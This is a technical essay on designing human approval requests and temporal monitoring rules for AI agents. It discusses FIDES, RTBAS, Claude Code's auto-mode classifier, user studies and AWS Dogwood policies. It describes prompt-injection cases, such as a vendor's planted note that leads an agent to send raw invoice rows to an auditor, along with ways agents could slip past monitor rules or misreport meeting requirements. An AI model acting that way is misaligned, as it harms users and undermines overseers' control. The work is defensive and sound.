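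Like FIDES, Prudentia keeps untrusted content in variables. Before opening a variable, the agent is meant to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the content and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. If it expects to need restricted tools, it can ask the user to endorse the content first. In one run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link. The agent noted that it would need no restricted tools after reading the calendar and the email. It opened both, accepted the untrusted label and finished without asking the user for approval.

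They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks in banking, messaging, travel and general workplace software. The table gives the average HITL load across the benchmark for four agents. The first asks about every action with significant effects, and the second is the same agent asking only when a rule is broken.

| Model | Asks about every significant action | Asks only about violations | FIDES | Prudentia |
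|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |

The second column shows the effect of the labels alone. With o3-mini, asking only about violations cut the load by a third, and the agent completed just as many tasks. Giving the agent the rules helped further. The paper's headline figure, a load up to 1.9 times lower than with FIDES, comes from o4-mini, where the load fell from 36.8 to 19.2 and the completion rate fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. With GPT-5, the load was 5.7 times lower, and the agent completed 72.7% of tasks without any request, up from 57.1%.

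GPT-4o's load tripled instead, and the share of tasks it completed without a request fell from 50.3% to 42.5%. It is the only non-reasoning model of the four, and Kolluri and colleagues found that reasoning models handle the added complexity better. All four are now old, and a current model would probably plan around the rules at least as well as GPT-5 did. This planning takes extra turns. On the banking tasks, o4-mini averaged 7.9 turns with Prudentia and 3.4 with FIDES.

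WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, places attacks on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit while the agent comments on a post or upvotes it. An agent that asked about every significant action needed between 1.0 and 3.7 requests per task on average, depending on the model and site. Prudentia needed none, and no attack succeeded. But an agent can upvote a post without reading what strangers wrote, so these tasks never forced it to choose between reading untrusted text and acting without approval. Tasks that depend on such text will still produce requests.

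A low load is also reassuring only to the extent that the monitor's rules cover unsafe actions. Prudentia cannot switch off the checks, but an agent that knows the rules could find actions they don't cover, which would lower the load just as a safe plan would.

### Automatic review before the request

Another way to reduce requests is to examine the evidence more closely before bothering anyone. RTBAS does this for labels. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, add a screener that decides, before each step, which parts of the agent's history are relevant to it. The system then does the following:

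1. It joins the labels of the relevant parts only, which limits label creep.
2. It hides from the model everything with a more restrictive label than that join.
3. The model chooses its next call from what remains.
4. If the join fits the limits on that tool, the call runs. If not, the system asks the user.

The second step makes the screener's mistakes less dangerous. If the screener wrongly treats a private document as irrelevant, the model can't see it. The agent may then fail at its task, but it can't leak the document as long as the labels are right.

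Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks involving payments, flights and shopping, and decided by hand which calls needed the user's confirmation. A system that asked about every call made needless requests in 11 of the tasks. Using a language model as the screener reduced this to 3 tasks, and using a screener based on attention reduced it to 6. Both screeners failed to ask in 4 tasks where they should have. Because the set is small and the same researchers built the system, the finding that screeners reduce needless requests is more reliable than the size of the reduction.

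The RTBAS paper also reports a test on AgentDojo without a person, in which the system skipped every call that would have led to a request. It stopped every attack that violated its policy, but in the messaging tasks without attacks, the agent completed only 22% or 33% of tasks, depending on the screener. Many of these tasks require the agent to read an outside website and act on what it finds. Better screening can't remove the request in such cases, because the action does depend on untrusted text.

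*SIEVE* (2025) adds an automatic adjudicator between the fixed check and the user. The system turns the user's instruction into a graph of expected actions and compares each proposed call with that graph. A call can match, deviate or remain unresolved, and deviations and unresolved calls go to the adjudicator. A deviation becomes part of the plan only if the adjudicator approves it or the user explicitly confirms it.

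### Auto mode and its fallback

Claude Code's auto mode reviews actions automatically. It has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans since August 2026, after tests in which it stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for an action. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without review. Edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse through version control, also run without review. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that takes the approver's place.

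The classifier's quick first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons about the same evidence before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced that to 0.4%. The second pass also let more dangerous actions through, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

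The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps out most planted text. In the GitHub attack, the classifier could see that the agent had read .env and then proposed a public comment, but not the issue that caused the agent to do so. Anthropic argues that this rarely matters, because sending secrets outside goes against the user's wishes whatever prompted it. However, the classifier can't trace where data came from. If an agent proposes to cancel a job with a certain ID, the classifier can't tell whether the ID came from a database or the agent made it up, so it would be a poor way to enforce a rule that a payee's details must come from a lookup.

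When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than a way around the block. Most blocks therefore never reach the user. The exception is a fallback that depends on the session's history:

return to manual approval if blocks in a row ≥ 3 or blocks in the session ≥ 20

This trigger also depends on the agent's history, and the monitor needs only two counters to apply it, one for consecutive blocks and one for total blocks in the session. The same proposed command can lead to another automatic refusal or to a return to manual approval, depending on how many blocks came before it. The consecutive count detects an agent that keeps attempting something forbidden. The session total detects one that mixes forbidden attempts with harmless actions, which would keep resetting the consecutive count. If nobody is present because the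 agent is running as part of a script, the system ends the process instead of returning to manual approval.

The trigger measures persistence rather than danger. If each call had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 calls on average, which is possible in a very long session. Three wrongful blocks in a row would be extremely rare by chance. But an agent that needs something legitimate may try several versions of the same action, and the classifier may misjudge them all. A person can stop an agent that is pushing too far or correct a classifier that keeps making the same mistake. However, a serious violation that the classifier misses doesn't add to either counter.

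### When an earlier check saves time

Rules about an agent's past steps tend to fire late, because the steps that make an action forbidden must come first. By then the agent may have done a lot of work based on a mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of checks as a problem of minimising the user's time. The researchers watched eight people supervise agents. These people typically checked whether the result looked right, looked back for the first error, explained the correction, and waited while the agent redid the work from that point.

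Their model estimates the time these stages will take. Suppose that the user has verified everything up to step i and that the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. Diagnosis takes longer when the first error is further from the last check, and redoing takes longer when the agent continued further after the error. V(j) is the expected time to finish from step j when the later checks are placed to minimize it. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and chooses the next check that gives the lowest T.

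A two-step task shows that an extra check saves time only when errors are common enough. In this example, confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one minute, and the time for explaining corrections is left out because it does not affect where the checks should go. If each step succeeds 85% of the time, confirming, inspecting and redoing take 2.4 minutes on average with a single check at the end and 3.1 with a check after each step. If each step succeeds only half the time, they take 8.5 minutes with the single check and 8.0 with two.

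In an experiment with 48 people and a simulated agent, checks chosen by the model reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with one check at the end. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased the time by 4.5% when the error came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the extra checks.

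The model can help decide whether to ask before an agent reads an untrusted document or wait until the agent proposes a forbidden action based on it. It should not be used to decide whether a dangerous action needs approval at all. Because the model optimizes only for time, it would skip a check on a payment that the agent almost always gets right. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

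### Who should answer

The user is the natural approver when the question is what they meant, because only they know whether "clean up old branches" included the ones on the shared server. AWS recommends built-in confirmation for interactive software where the user is also the approver, and a separate workflow where reviewers have their own role. But many history-dependent rules protect someone other than the user, and in those cases the user's consent isn't enough.

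Microsoft gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read anything it writes using them, so the monitor stops its reply to Marco. Alex can say whether the draft contains the figures, but Priya or whoever controls their release should decide whether Marco may have them. If the request went only to Alex, Alex would answer both questions with one decision.

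A manager or a specialist team is a better choice when the action commits the organisation. In Microsoft's tutorial, a manager approves a $5,000 transfer, and the compliance team rejects a promotional email to 10,000 customers. The software can also require agreement from a set number of reviewers. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to permit it. Its examples include permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. A user may likewise be able to start a task without having the authority to approve everything it leads to.

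A security team can judge whether an attack is under way, but it may not know whether a particular customer should receive a particular file. Sending every request to that team also creates a queue. AWS therefore recommends naming backup reviewers and a route to management for when the first reviewer is unavailable. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also lets a more authorised agent or an external workflow answer instead of a person, which makes sense for routine questions covered by a clear rule.

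The default choice of whom to ask can fail badly, as it could at the bank that Kaptein and colleagues describe, which has a barrier between its advisory and trading sides. Suppose an adviser there asks an agent to prepare a client briefing, and the agent reads data on a pending deal and then tries to delegate some market analysis to the trading side's agent. The monitor stops the call and, by default, asks the adviser to approve it.

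The adviser can't approve the request, even if they honestly consider the analysis useful and harmless. The barrier exists to restrict what people on the advisory side can pass on, and it would not restrict them if any of them could waive it. A trader can't approve the request either, because a request with enough detail to judge would reveal the deal. It has to go to someone who is allowed to see both sides and has the authority to decide, such as a compliance officer. The rule should name the approver, since the monitor can't infer from the trace who is entitled to make an exception.

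## What the request should show and how to judge it

A compliance officer with full authority can still decide badly if the request leaves out the facts that matter. In the invoice case from Hossain and colleagues, a vendor's planted note has led the agent to fill report.csv with raw invoice rows, and it now proposes to email the file to an auditor who should receive "summary totals only". An ordinary approval request might read:

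> The agent wants to email report.csv to the external auditor. Allow or refuse?

The email breaks the user's restriction only because of where the file's contents came from, and the request doesn't show that source. Nothing in the request looks wrong, and the action fits the task, because the user wanted the auditor to receive something.

The checks people usually make would not help much in the invoice case. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about the permission requests they get from coding agents. Of the 107 who answered this part, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. Some said they focus on one part, with 31.8% checking the named file and 25.2% the command or title. In the invoice case, those parts look right. About two-thirds of respondents said they are less likely to allow an action that does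 not fit the task, but the invoice action does fit it.

Attaching the whole trace would supply the missing fact, but the approver would have to find the two or three steps that matter and work out how they connect, which is slow in a long task. Hossain and colleagues designed a request in which the software makes these connections and the approver can check them.

### Four principles

The design rests on four principles:

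1. Restate the user's intent. Quote the original restriction word for word, so that the approver does not have to judge from memory.
2. Bind the request to the exact action. Show the tool, file and recipient as the monitor recorded them, without relying on the agent's paraphrase.
3. Compose the consequence. Describe in one statement what the pending action and the relevant earlier steps would do together.
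4. Keep every claim checkable. Link the statement to the recorded events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

An experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests why the first principle matters. Participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Across the group that set standing rules in advance, the agent carried out 148 overreaching actions, 133 of which participants had approved when the system asked. A person who considers only whether an action seems acceptable can miss that nobody requested it. Showing the original instruction beside the action should make the two easier to compare, though Yan did not test this.

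A request must show the exact action, but that is often not enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of file incidents involving agents, attributes 31 of them partly to approval prompts that displayed a command without its effect on the user's files. It gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command is short and looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. The third principle is meant to close this gap between a command and its effect.

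In Microsoft's example policy for Teams, the rule generates the statement of the effect by inserting the IDs of the people who would gain access into a fixed sentence. Because no language model writes the sentence, planted text cannot make it sound harmless. But few approvers recognise a colleague by user ID, so "Marco would be able to read the sales figures for the first time" would be much clearer.

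Hossain and colleagues built a screen that shows the user's instruction first, then the file's history and a card with the pending email, and finally the combined effect, directly above the buttons. The approver can open each supporting event. The screen never labels the action a violation, because the study compared the screen with an ordinary log, and a verdict would have given one group information the other lacked.

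A deployed system has less reason to withhold the monitor's verdict from the approver. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) distinguishes systems that prompt users to judge compliance themselves from systems that report a violation they have already detected. In the second kind, the approver can guess that some rule fired because a request arrived, so the request may as well name the rule. It should present the verdict separately from the facts so that the approver can still conclude that the monitor is wrong.

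### A specimen request

The example below applies the principles to the invoice case. The attack and the role of event E03 come from Hossain and colleagues, and the other details are illustrative.

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Reason for asking | The monitor judges that this email would break the user's restriction on what the auditor may receive. |
| Instruction in the original words | "Reconcile the supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only." |
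| Exact action | Tool: send_email. Recipient: the external auditor, who is on the approved list. Copies: none. Attachment: report.csv, 214 rows (open file). |
| Earlier steps that matter | E01: read 214 supplier invoices. E02: read a note from a vendor. E03: selected the raw invoice rows. E04: wrote the selected rows to report.csv. (Open any step, or the full log.) |
| Origin of the data | The contents of report.csv come from the supplier invoices by direct copying. The record contains no step that added rows together. The vendor's note is untrusted text from outside the company. |
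| Combined effect | The auditor would receive 214 individual invoice rows, including vendor names and bank details. |
| Missing evidence | The agent read the vendor's note before it selected the rows, but the monitor cannot tell whether the note caused the selection. The monitor also cannot see whether the auditor's mailbox forwards messages to anyone else. |
| Possible answers | Allow this email. Refuse this email and ask for totals instead. Refuse and stop the task. Ask for more evidence. |

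The request lists four events, although the task may have involved many more. The monitor can choose these four because it has tracked which steps each file came from. The list includes E02 even though no data from the note ended up in report.csv. Without E02, the approver would think the agent had misread its instructions and would have no reason to suspect an attack.

Instructions in the vendor's note that misled the agent could also mislead the approver, for example by claiming that the auditor has asked for the full rows. The request should therefore link to the note rather than display it, and clearly mark the text as a quotation from an outside source when the approver opens it.

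The line on the combined effect has to come from the monitor's record. If the agent wrote it after following the planted instructions, it could describe report.csv as a summary, and the approver would see a false statement right above the buttons.

### How people judged four versions of the request

Hossain and colleagues tested their design on 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, who played the part of approvers. Each saw one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. After two practice rounds, each person decided on 12 requests, six harmless and six that would have broken the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, in tasks of up to 12 steps.

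The first interface showed only a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments. The third added the user's original instruction and a full chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, arranged according to the four principles.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
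| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With instruction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by the principles | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

With only the short description, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Adding facts and then rearranging them lowered that rate by 30.8 percentage points, of which 22.5 came from the added facts alone. Approvals of harmless requests fell by only 5.9 points across the same changes, so participants had not simply become more suspicious of every request.

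The effect of the arrangement is less certain. The raw difference in unsafe approvals between the last two interfaces is 8.3 points. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The arrangement probably helps, but the data are compatible with no effect or a slight harm. The gain in comprehension is similarly uncertain, at 5.1 points after adjustment (interval −4.1 to 14.8). Only the time saving has an interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The estimate is about 5.4 seconds per decision, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

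People also found the two fuller interfaces more demanding. On a standard workload questionnaire, these scored 44.3 and 43.0, compared with 27.3 for the short description, so arranging the evidence did little to make it less tiring to read. An organisation that adopts the fuller request should expect each decision to take about twice as long as with a bare prompt, which is another reason to send fewer requests.

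The design had no advantage when the violation ran through several intermediate steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests (23%) with the log and the same number with the arranged version. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too short to convey a long chain. But the advantage may instead have disappeared because people using the log did unusually well on these cases. Their average approval rate over all unsafe requests was 32.5%, while people using the arranged version averaged about 23%, so they did about as well as usual. With 30 decisions on each side, either pattern could be chance.

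A longer chain still calls for more than one sentence. Suppose the agent had copied the rows into a working sheet, filtered the sheet, exported it and compressed the result. "This file comes from raw invoice rows" would still be true, but it would not reveal whether any step along the way had replaced the rows with totals. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation, such as:

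```
supplier invoices -- copied --> working sheet -- filtered --> export.csv -- compressed --> report.zip
```

An approver can see from this line that none of the operations adds anything up. They can then open the one step they doubt, which here would probably be the filter.

Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, whereas violations are much rarer in practice. Every statement of the combined effect was also correct, so the study doesn't show how people would respond when the monitor is wrong. A confident but false summary could mislead them more than a plain log would, and Hossain and colleagues propose testing this with deliberately faulty summaries.

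### Faster review and false confidence

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a better display of an agent's steps improves people's judgements. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a visual display of coding agents' traces with the ordinary logs of OpenCode, a coding agent. Participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about real sessions, such as where an error occurred or what caused it. With the visual display, accuracy rose from 76% to 95%, and the average time per question fell from 99.7 to 44.0 seconds.

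Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had much less success. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising agents that browse the web. In the first study, they used its existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, one participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to an order, although the browser showed only two.

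The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between designs, so the exact gaps mean little. People's explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew attention to that process.

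For the last study, the researchers joined the checklist to the full trace. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. They then compared this version with the original display:

| | Original display | Checklist linked to the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
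| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy was negligible, at 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. People found errors faster, but when they missed one they were much surer of themselves. The standardised effect on their confidence was large (0.85), but with so few people the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

The green ticks may explain part of this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. In an approval request, any such mark should come from the monitor's record, and a requirement without evidence should stay marked as unknown. In the second study, one participant ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the other two designs made the results seem more certain than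 they were.

Hossain and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict this. Their arranged version improved the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right, from 0.164 to 0.143. But the Brier score also improves when people make fewer mistakes, so approvers could score better overall and still be too sure of the mistakes that remain.

Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from the kind of question they asked. Each question in *From Watching to Steering* named what participants should look for. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether a whole result was correct, and people tended to check whatever was easiest, such as the arithmetic. An approval request can be more like the first study's questions if it names the restriction at stake and the relevant evidence.

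### What deployed requests contain

Most requests in use come nowhere near the specimen. Wang and colleagues examined the public documentation of 21 agent systems up to April 2026 and found that 15 of them ask for approval while the agent is running. They describe six levels of information:

| What the approver sees | Examples |
|---|---|
| A bare question, without context | ChatGPT Actions; Manus by default |
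| The raw command or call | Claude Code by default |
| The command and an explanation of the risk | Gemini CLI when an agent needs wider permissions; checkpoints in Microsoft Agent Framework |
| The proposed changes to a file, line by line | file edits in Claude Code; code review in Devin |
| An outline of the agent's plan | Devin |
| A summary with details on demand | GitHub Copilot's agent mode; Cursor's administrator settings |

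Approvers get the most information about the less common kinds of request. They can see every changed line in a file edit, and they can read a plan before approving it. The typical request is for a single command, and it often shows only one line of text. None of the six levels, as Wang and colleagues describe them, connects the action to the earlier steps that make it forbidden.

The first two levels roughly match the first two interfaces in the user study, where people approved 55.0% and 43.3% of the unsafe requests. Real users know their own work better than volunteers know a scripted scenario, so their approval rates may differ. But they can't tell from that knowledge what an agent put into a file ten steps ago.

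Michael and Roesner found something similar when they used five commercial agents themselves in May and June 2026. Four of the five, including Claude and Codex, relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. These prompts appear without the system having detected a violation, so the user has to notice any violation. A history-dependent rule helps the approver more, because the monitor has already identified the steps that triggered it. The request should include those steps.

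Some products have begun to include it. FIDES requests contain the label that caused the violation. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has an experimental mode that opens a dialog when a call breaks an information-flow rule, though so far it covers only some of GitHub's own tools. Microsoft suggests that such dialogs could highlight where untrusted data came from, or which data would reach new people and who they are. In the GitHub attack, the dialog would then name the stranger's issue and the .env file instead of showing only the word "private".

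### The approver's questions in order

Even a complete request can fail if the approver looks at the wrong part of it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents' work, some of which contained a hidden defect. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Neither the amount of checking they did nor their confidence was a good sign that a review was sound.

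A fixed order of questions can direct attention to the evidence that decides the matter:

1. What did the user allow, and what did they forbid?
2. What exactly will happen if I approve?
3. What is the data in this action made from, and which recorded steps prove it?
4. Taken together, would the result break the restriction?
5. Did the user's request lead to this action, or did text from somewhere else?
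6. Is any evidence missing that could change my answer?
7. If I am wrong, can anyone undo the harm?

The request shows the restriction before the agent's steps because people who read the steps first tend to approve a process that looks reasonable. In the specimen, the user allowed the auditor to have only summary totals. The approver should decide what counts as a total before opening the file. Otherwise, they could easily accept a tidy table as a summary.

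To answer the second question, the approver opens report.csv and finds the decisive evidence within a few seconds: the file has 214 rows, one for each invoice, and each row includes an invoice number. The file's name and the recipient's place on the approved list are irrelevant to this question.

Events E03 and E04 then confirm that the agent selected the raw rows and wrote them to the file, with no step in between that added them up. Here the record and the file agree. If they did not, for example because the file held totals that no recorded step had calculated, the approver should find out why before deciding. The agent might have used a tool that the monitor does not observe, or someone might have replaced the file.

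The fourth answer is therefore that the auditor would receive individual invoices, which the user ruled out. This is enough reason for the approver to refuse the email, even without proof of an attack.

The fifth question affects what happens after the refusal. If the agent had only misunderstood the instruction, the approver could refuse the email and ask for totals. But E02 shows that the agent read an outsider's note just before it chose the raw rows. If the note contains instructions to the agent, the approver should stop the task, because the text is still in the agent's context and could influence whatever it does next, including how it prepares the totals. Someone should also check what else the agent did after reading the note.

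The request lists two questions the monitor cannot resolve: whether the note caused the selection, and whether the auditor's mailbox forwards messages. Neither answer could make this email acceptable, so the approver doesn't need to wait for them. If report.csv had contained only totals, forwarding might have mattered, depending on how confidential the totals were.

With slightly different facts, the same questions lead to other answers:

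| What the approver finds | Answer |
|---|---|
| The file contains only totals, and the record includes the step that calculated them. | Approve. The monitor has raised a false alarm. |
| The file contains individual rows, and nothing suggests outside influence. | Refuse this email and ask the agent to send totals. |
| The file contains individual rows, and the vendor's note told the agent to include them. | Refuse, stop the task and report the note. |
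| The file is encrypted, and the monitor has no record of how the agent made it. | Ask for more evidence. |
| The user has since decided that the auditor may have the rows, and confirms this directly. | Approve, if the user has the authority to share them. |

Some cases are harder to judge than the table suggests. Suppose the file lists one total per supplier. If a supplier sent only one invoice, its total is the amount on that invoice, so the file can still reveal some of the raw data. The trace doesn't show whether the user minds, so the approver should ask the user a concrete question, such as "Nine suppliers sent only one invoice. May the auditor see those amounts?"

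When evidence is missing, the approver should get it from the file, the monitor's record, the service that the tool contacted or the user, rather than from the agent. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues responds to deletion requests by asking the agent why it wants to delete something. The answer may be a useful hint about where to look, but it should not count as evidence, because whatever misled the agent can also shape its explanation. The agent's report that the user has agreed is not enough either, which is why the last row of the table requires the user to confirm it directly.

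A refusal should also state what it rules out. Salerno and colleagues recommend that systems let people distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. If the approver of the specimen request only clicks "refuse", the agent may take the attachment to be the problem and try again with the same rows pasted into the email. Writing "Do not send individual invoice rows in any form; totals per supplier are fine" rules out that workaround and lets the agent finish the job.

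If nobody can supply the missing evidence, the approver should decide based on the last question. Here the approver should refuse, because nobody can take the rows back once the auditor has opened them, and totals that arrive a day late usually do little harm. The approver can reasonably accept more doubt about a step that is easy to reverse, such as saving a draft in the user's own folder.

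## What an approval permits: one action, cleared data or a standing exception

An approver who allows a public comment has usually examined only that comment. The system's builder has to decide beforehand whether the approval also covers other actions, such as a second comment in the same task or similar comments next week.

Schneider's automaton makes the options precise. Once a program has read a file, the machine is in its "file read" state, which has no arrow for a send. The approver's yes can let the send through by adding any one of these arrows:

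```
One-time approval
[ file read ] -- this particular send --> [ file read ]

Cleared data
[ file read ] -- approver clears the file --> [ no file read ]

Standing exception, added to the rule for every later task
[ file read ] -- any send to the team --> [ file read ]
```

A one-time approval adds a transition for a single send. The state machine stays in the "file read" state, so the next send triggers a new request. If the approver clears the data instead, the machine returns to "no file read", and every send passes until the program reads another file. A standing exception changes the rule so that all sends of a certain kind pass, whatever the file contained, even in future tasks.

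In a system that labels data, clearing data can mean either endorsement, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted, or declassification, which relaxes its confidentiality label, for example from private to public.

### What each answer leaves in the record

After a one-time approval, the trace contains the person's answer and the action that followed. Later rules can test for both, so an approved email still counts towards a daily email limit. The trace must also show which call the person approved and whether that call has run. Otherwise the approval could satisfy a later check meant for a different action. This would happen under the sample rule from Kaptein and colleagues, which accepts any earlier approval.

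After an endorsement, the monitor should keep the old label in the record alongside the new one. If it overwrites "untrusted" with "trusted", nobody can later tell an email that a hurried user cleared from one that was trusted all along.

Standing exceptions leave the least evidence, because later traces show the allowed action but no approval request or answer. An investigator can explain that action only if the monitor stores the version of the rule in force at the time. Exceptions can also conflict with other rules. For example, if a rule requires a human approval in a high-risk agent's trace before any external action, an exception that suppresses the request leaves the trace without that approval.

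In FIDES, approving a call appears to leave the labels unchanged. Kolluri and colleagues, whose agent runs on FIDES, describe an agent that has read an untrusted email and then needs a separate approval for every restricted call. If the first approval had made the context trusted, the later calls would not need approval. In the GitHub attack, the context would therefore still be "untrusted, private" after the maintainer allowed the comment, and a second comment would trigger a second request even if it had the same text. The result of an approved call also takes the labels of the history, so the agent cannot use the call to produce data with cleaner labels. This default is safe but leads to more approval requests.

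### One approval for one trade

Dogwood, the rule language that AWS released in August 2026, has an operator that can make an approval expire. AWS applies Dogwood rules at AgentCore Gateway, a service that relays an agent's tool calls to the tools. The gateway stores the steps of each session as events. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, it records a "request" event when it authorises a call, a "response" event when a call succeeds, and an "error" event when it denies a call or the tool fails to complete one. Rules can match events by tool, event type, and input or output values.

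Two operators matter most for approvals. "Formerly within 1h B" is true if event B occurred in the last hour. "Not A since within 1h B" is true if B occurred in the last hour and A has not occurred after it. More exactly, at step i:

(not A since B) ⇔ for some step j ≤ i inside the time window, B occurred at j and A occurred at no step k with j < k ≤ i

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies this to a private bank where an agent trades on behalf of advisers. The bank's compliance team wants an adviser to approve any trade over $25,000, with one approval per trade. In simplified notation, the rule is:

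```
permit execute_trade when
    cost < 25000
    or ( no execute_trade has completed
         since, within 24h,
         approve_trade completed with status "approved" )
```

The word "completed" refers to response events. A trade has no response yet when the gateway checks it, so it cannot use up its own approval. Once the trade succeeds, its response event ends the approval, and the next large trade needs a new one. A trade that fails leaves only an error event, so the agent can try again under the same approval. Retrying is useful after a real failure, but it risks a duplicate order if the trade went through and only the confirmation was lost.

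Rules like this need testing. According to InfoQ, the automated reasoning tools for ordinary Cedar rules do not work on conditions about past events. A simple substitute is to write out short traces and work out the verdict on each by hand. The trade rule gives the right verdict when an adviser approves a trade, the agent makes it, and the agent then attempts another large one, but other traces reveal problems.

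Suppose the adviser approves a $30,000 purchase of stock A, and planted text then misleads the agent into submitting a $50,000 purchase of stock B. The rule allows the second purchase because its condition doesn't compare the trade with the approval. The full listing compares one field, eventResource, but that field identifies the gateway, so it is the same for every trade that goes through it.

Suppose the adviser approves the $30,000 purchase, but the agent first makes an unrelated $5,000 trade, which needs no approval. The rule as printed then denies the purchase because a trade has completed since the approval, and the adviser gets a second request for the same purchase. No money is at risk, but people who get repeated requests like this learn to approve them without reading them. Similarly, if the adviser approves two large trades before the agent makes either, the first to complete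 ends both approvals.

A rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a share sale only if, within the previous hour, someone approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares. However, the rule uses "formerly", so a sale doesn't use up the approval, and the agent can repeat the sale within that hour. A refund rule in AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* has the same weakness. A supervisor's approval applies to one disputed charge, but the rule doesn't prevent a second refund of that charge within 30 minutes. It also doesn't compare the refund amount with anything the supervisor saw.

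Combining the two approaches gives a better rule, again in simplified notation:

```
forbid execute_trade
when cost > 25000
unless ( no execute_trade with this order_id has completed
         since, within 1h,
         request_approval for this order_id returned approved: true )
```

The order_id has to stand for an order whose stock, quantity and price the trading system fixed before the adviser saw it. If the agent could change the quantity and keep the same order_id, the match would be worthless. In the table, A and B are large trades, C is a small one, and each verdict applies to the last trade in the trace:

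| Trace | Trade rule as printed | Share-sale conditions | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve A, trade A | allow | allow | allow |
| approve A, trade B | allow | deny | deny |
| approve A, trade C, trade A | deny | allow | allow |
| approve A, trade A, trade A again | deny | allow | deny |
| approve A, approve B, trade A, trade B | deny | allow | allow |

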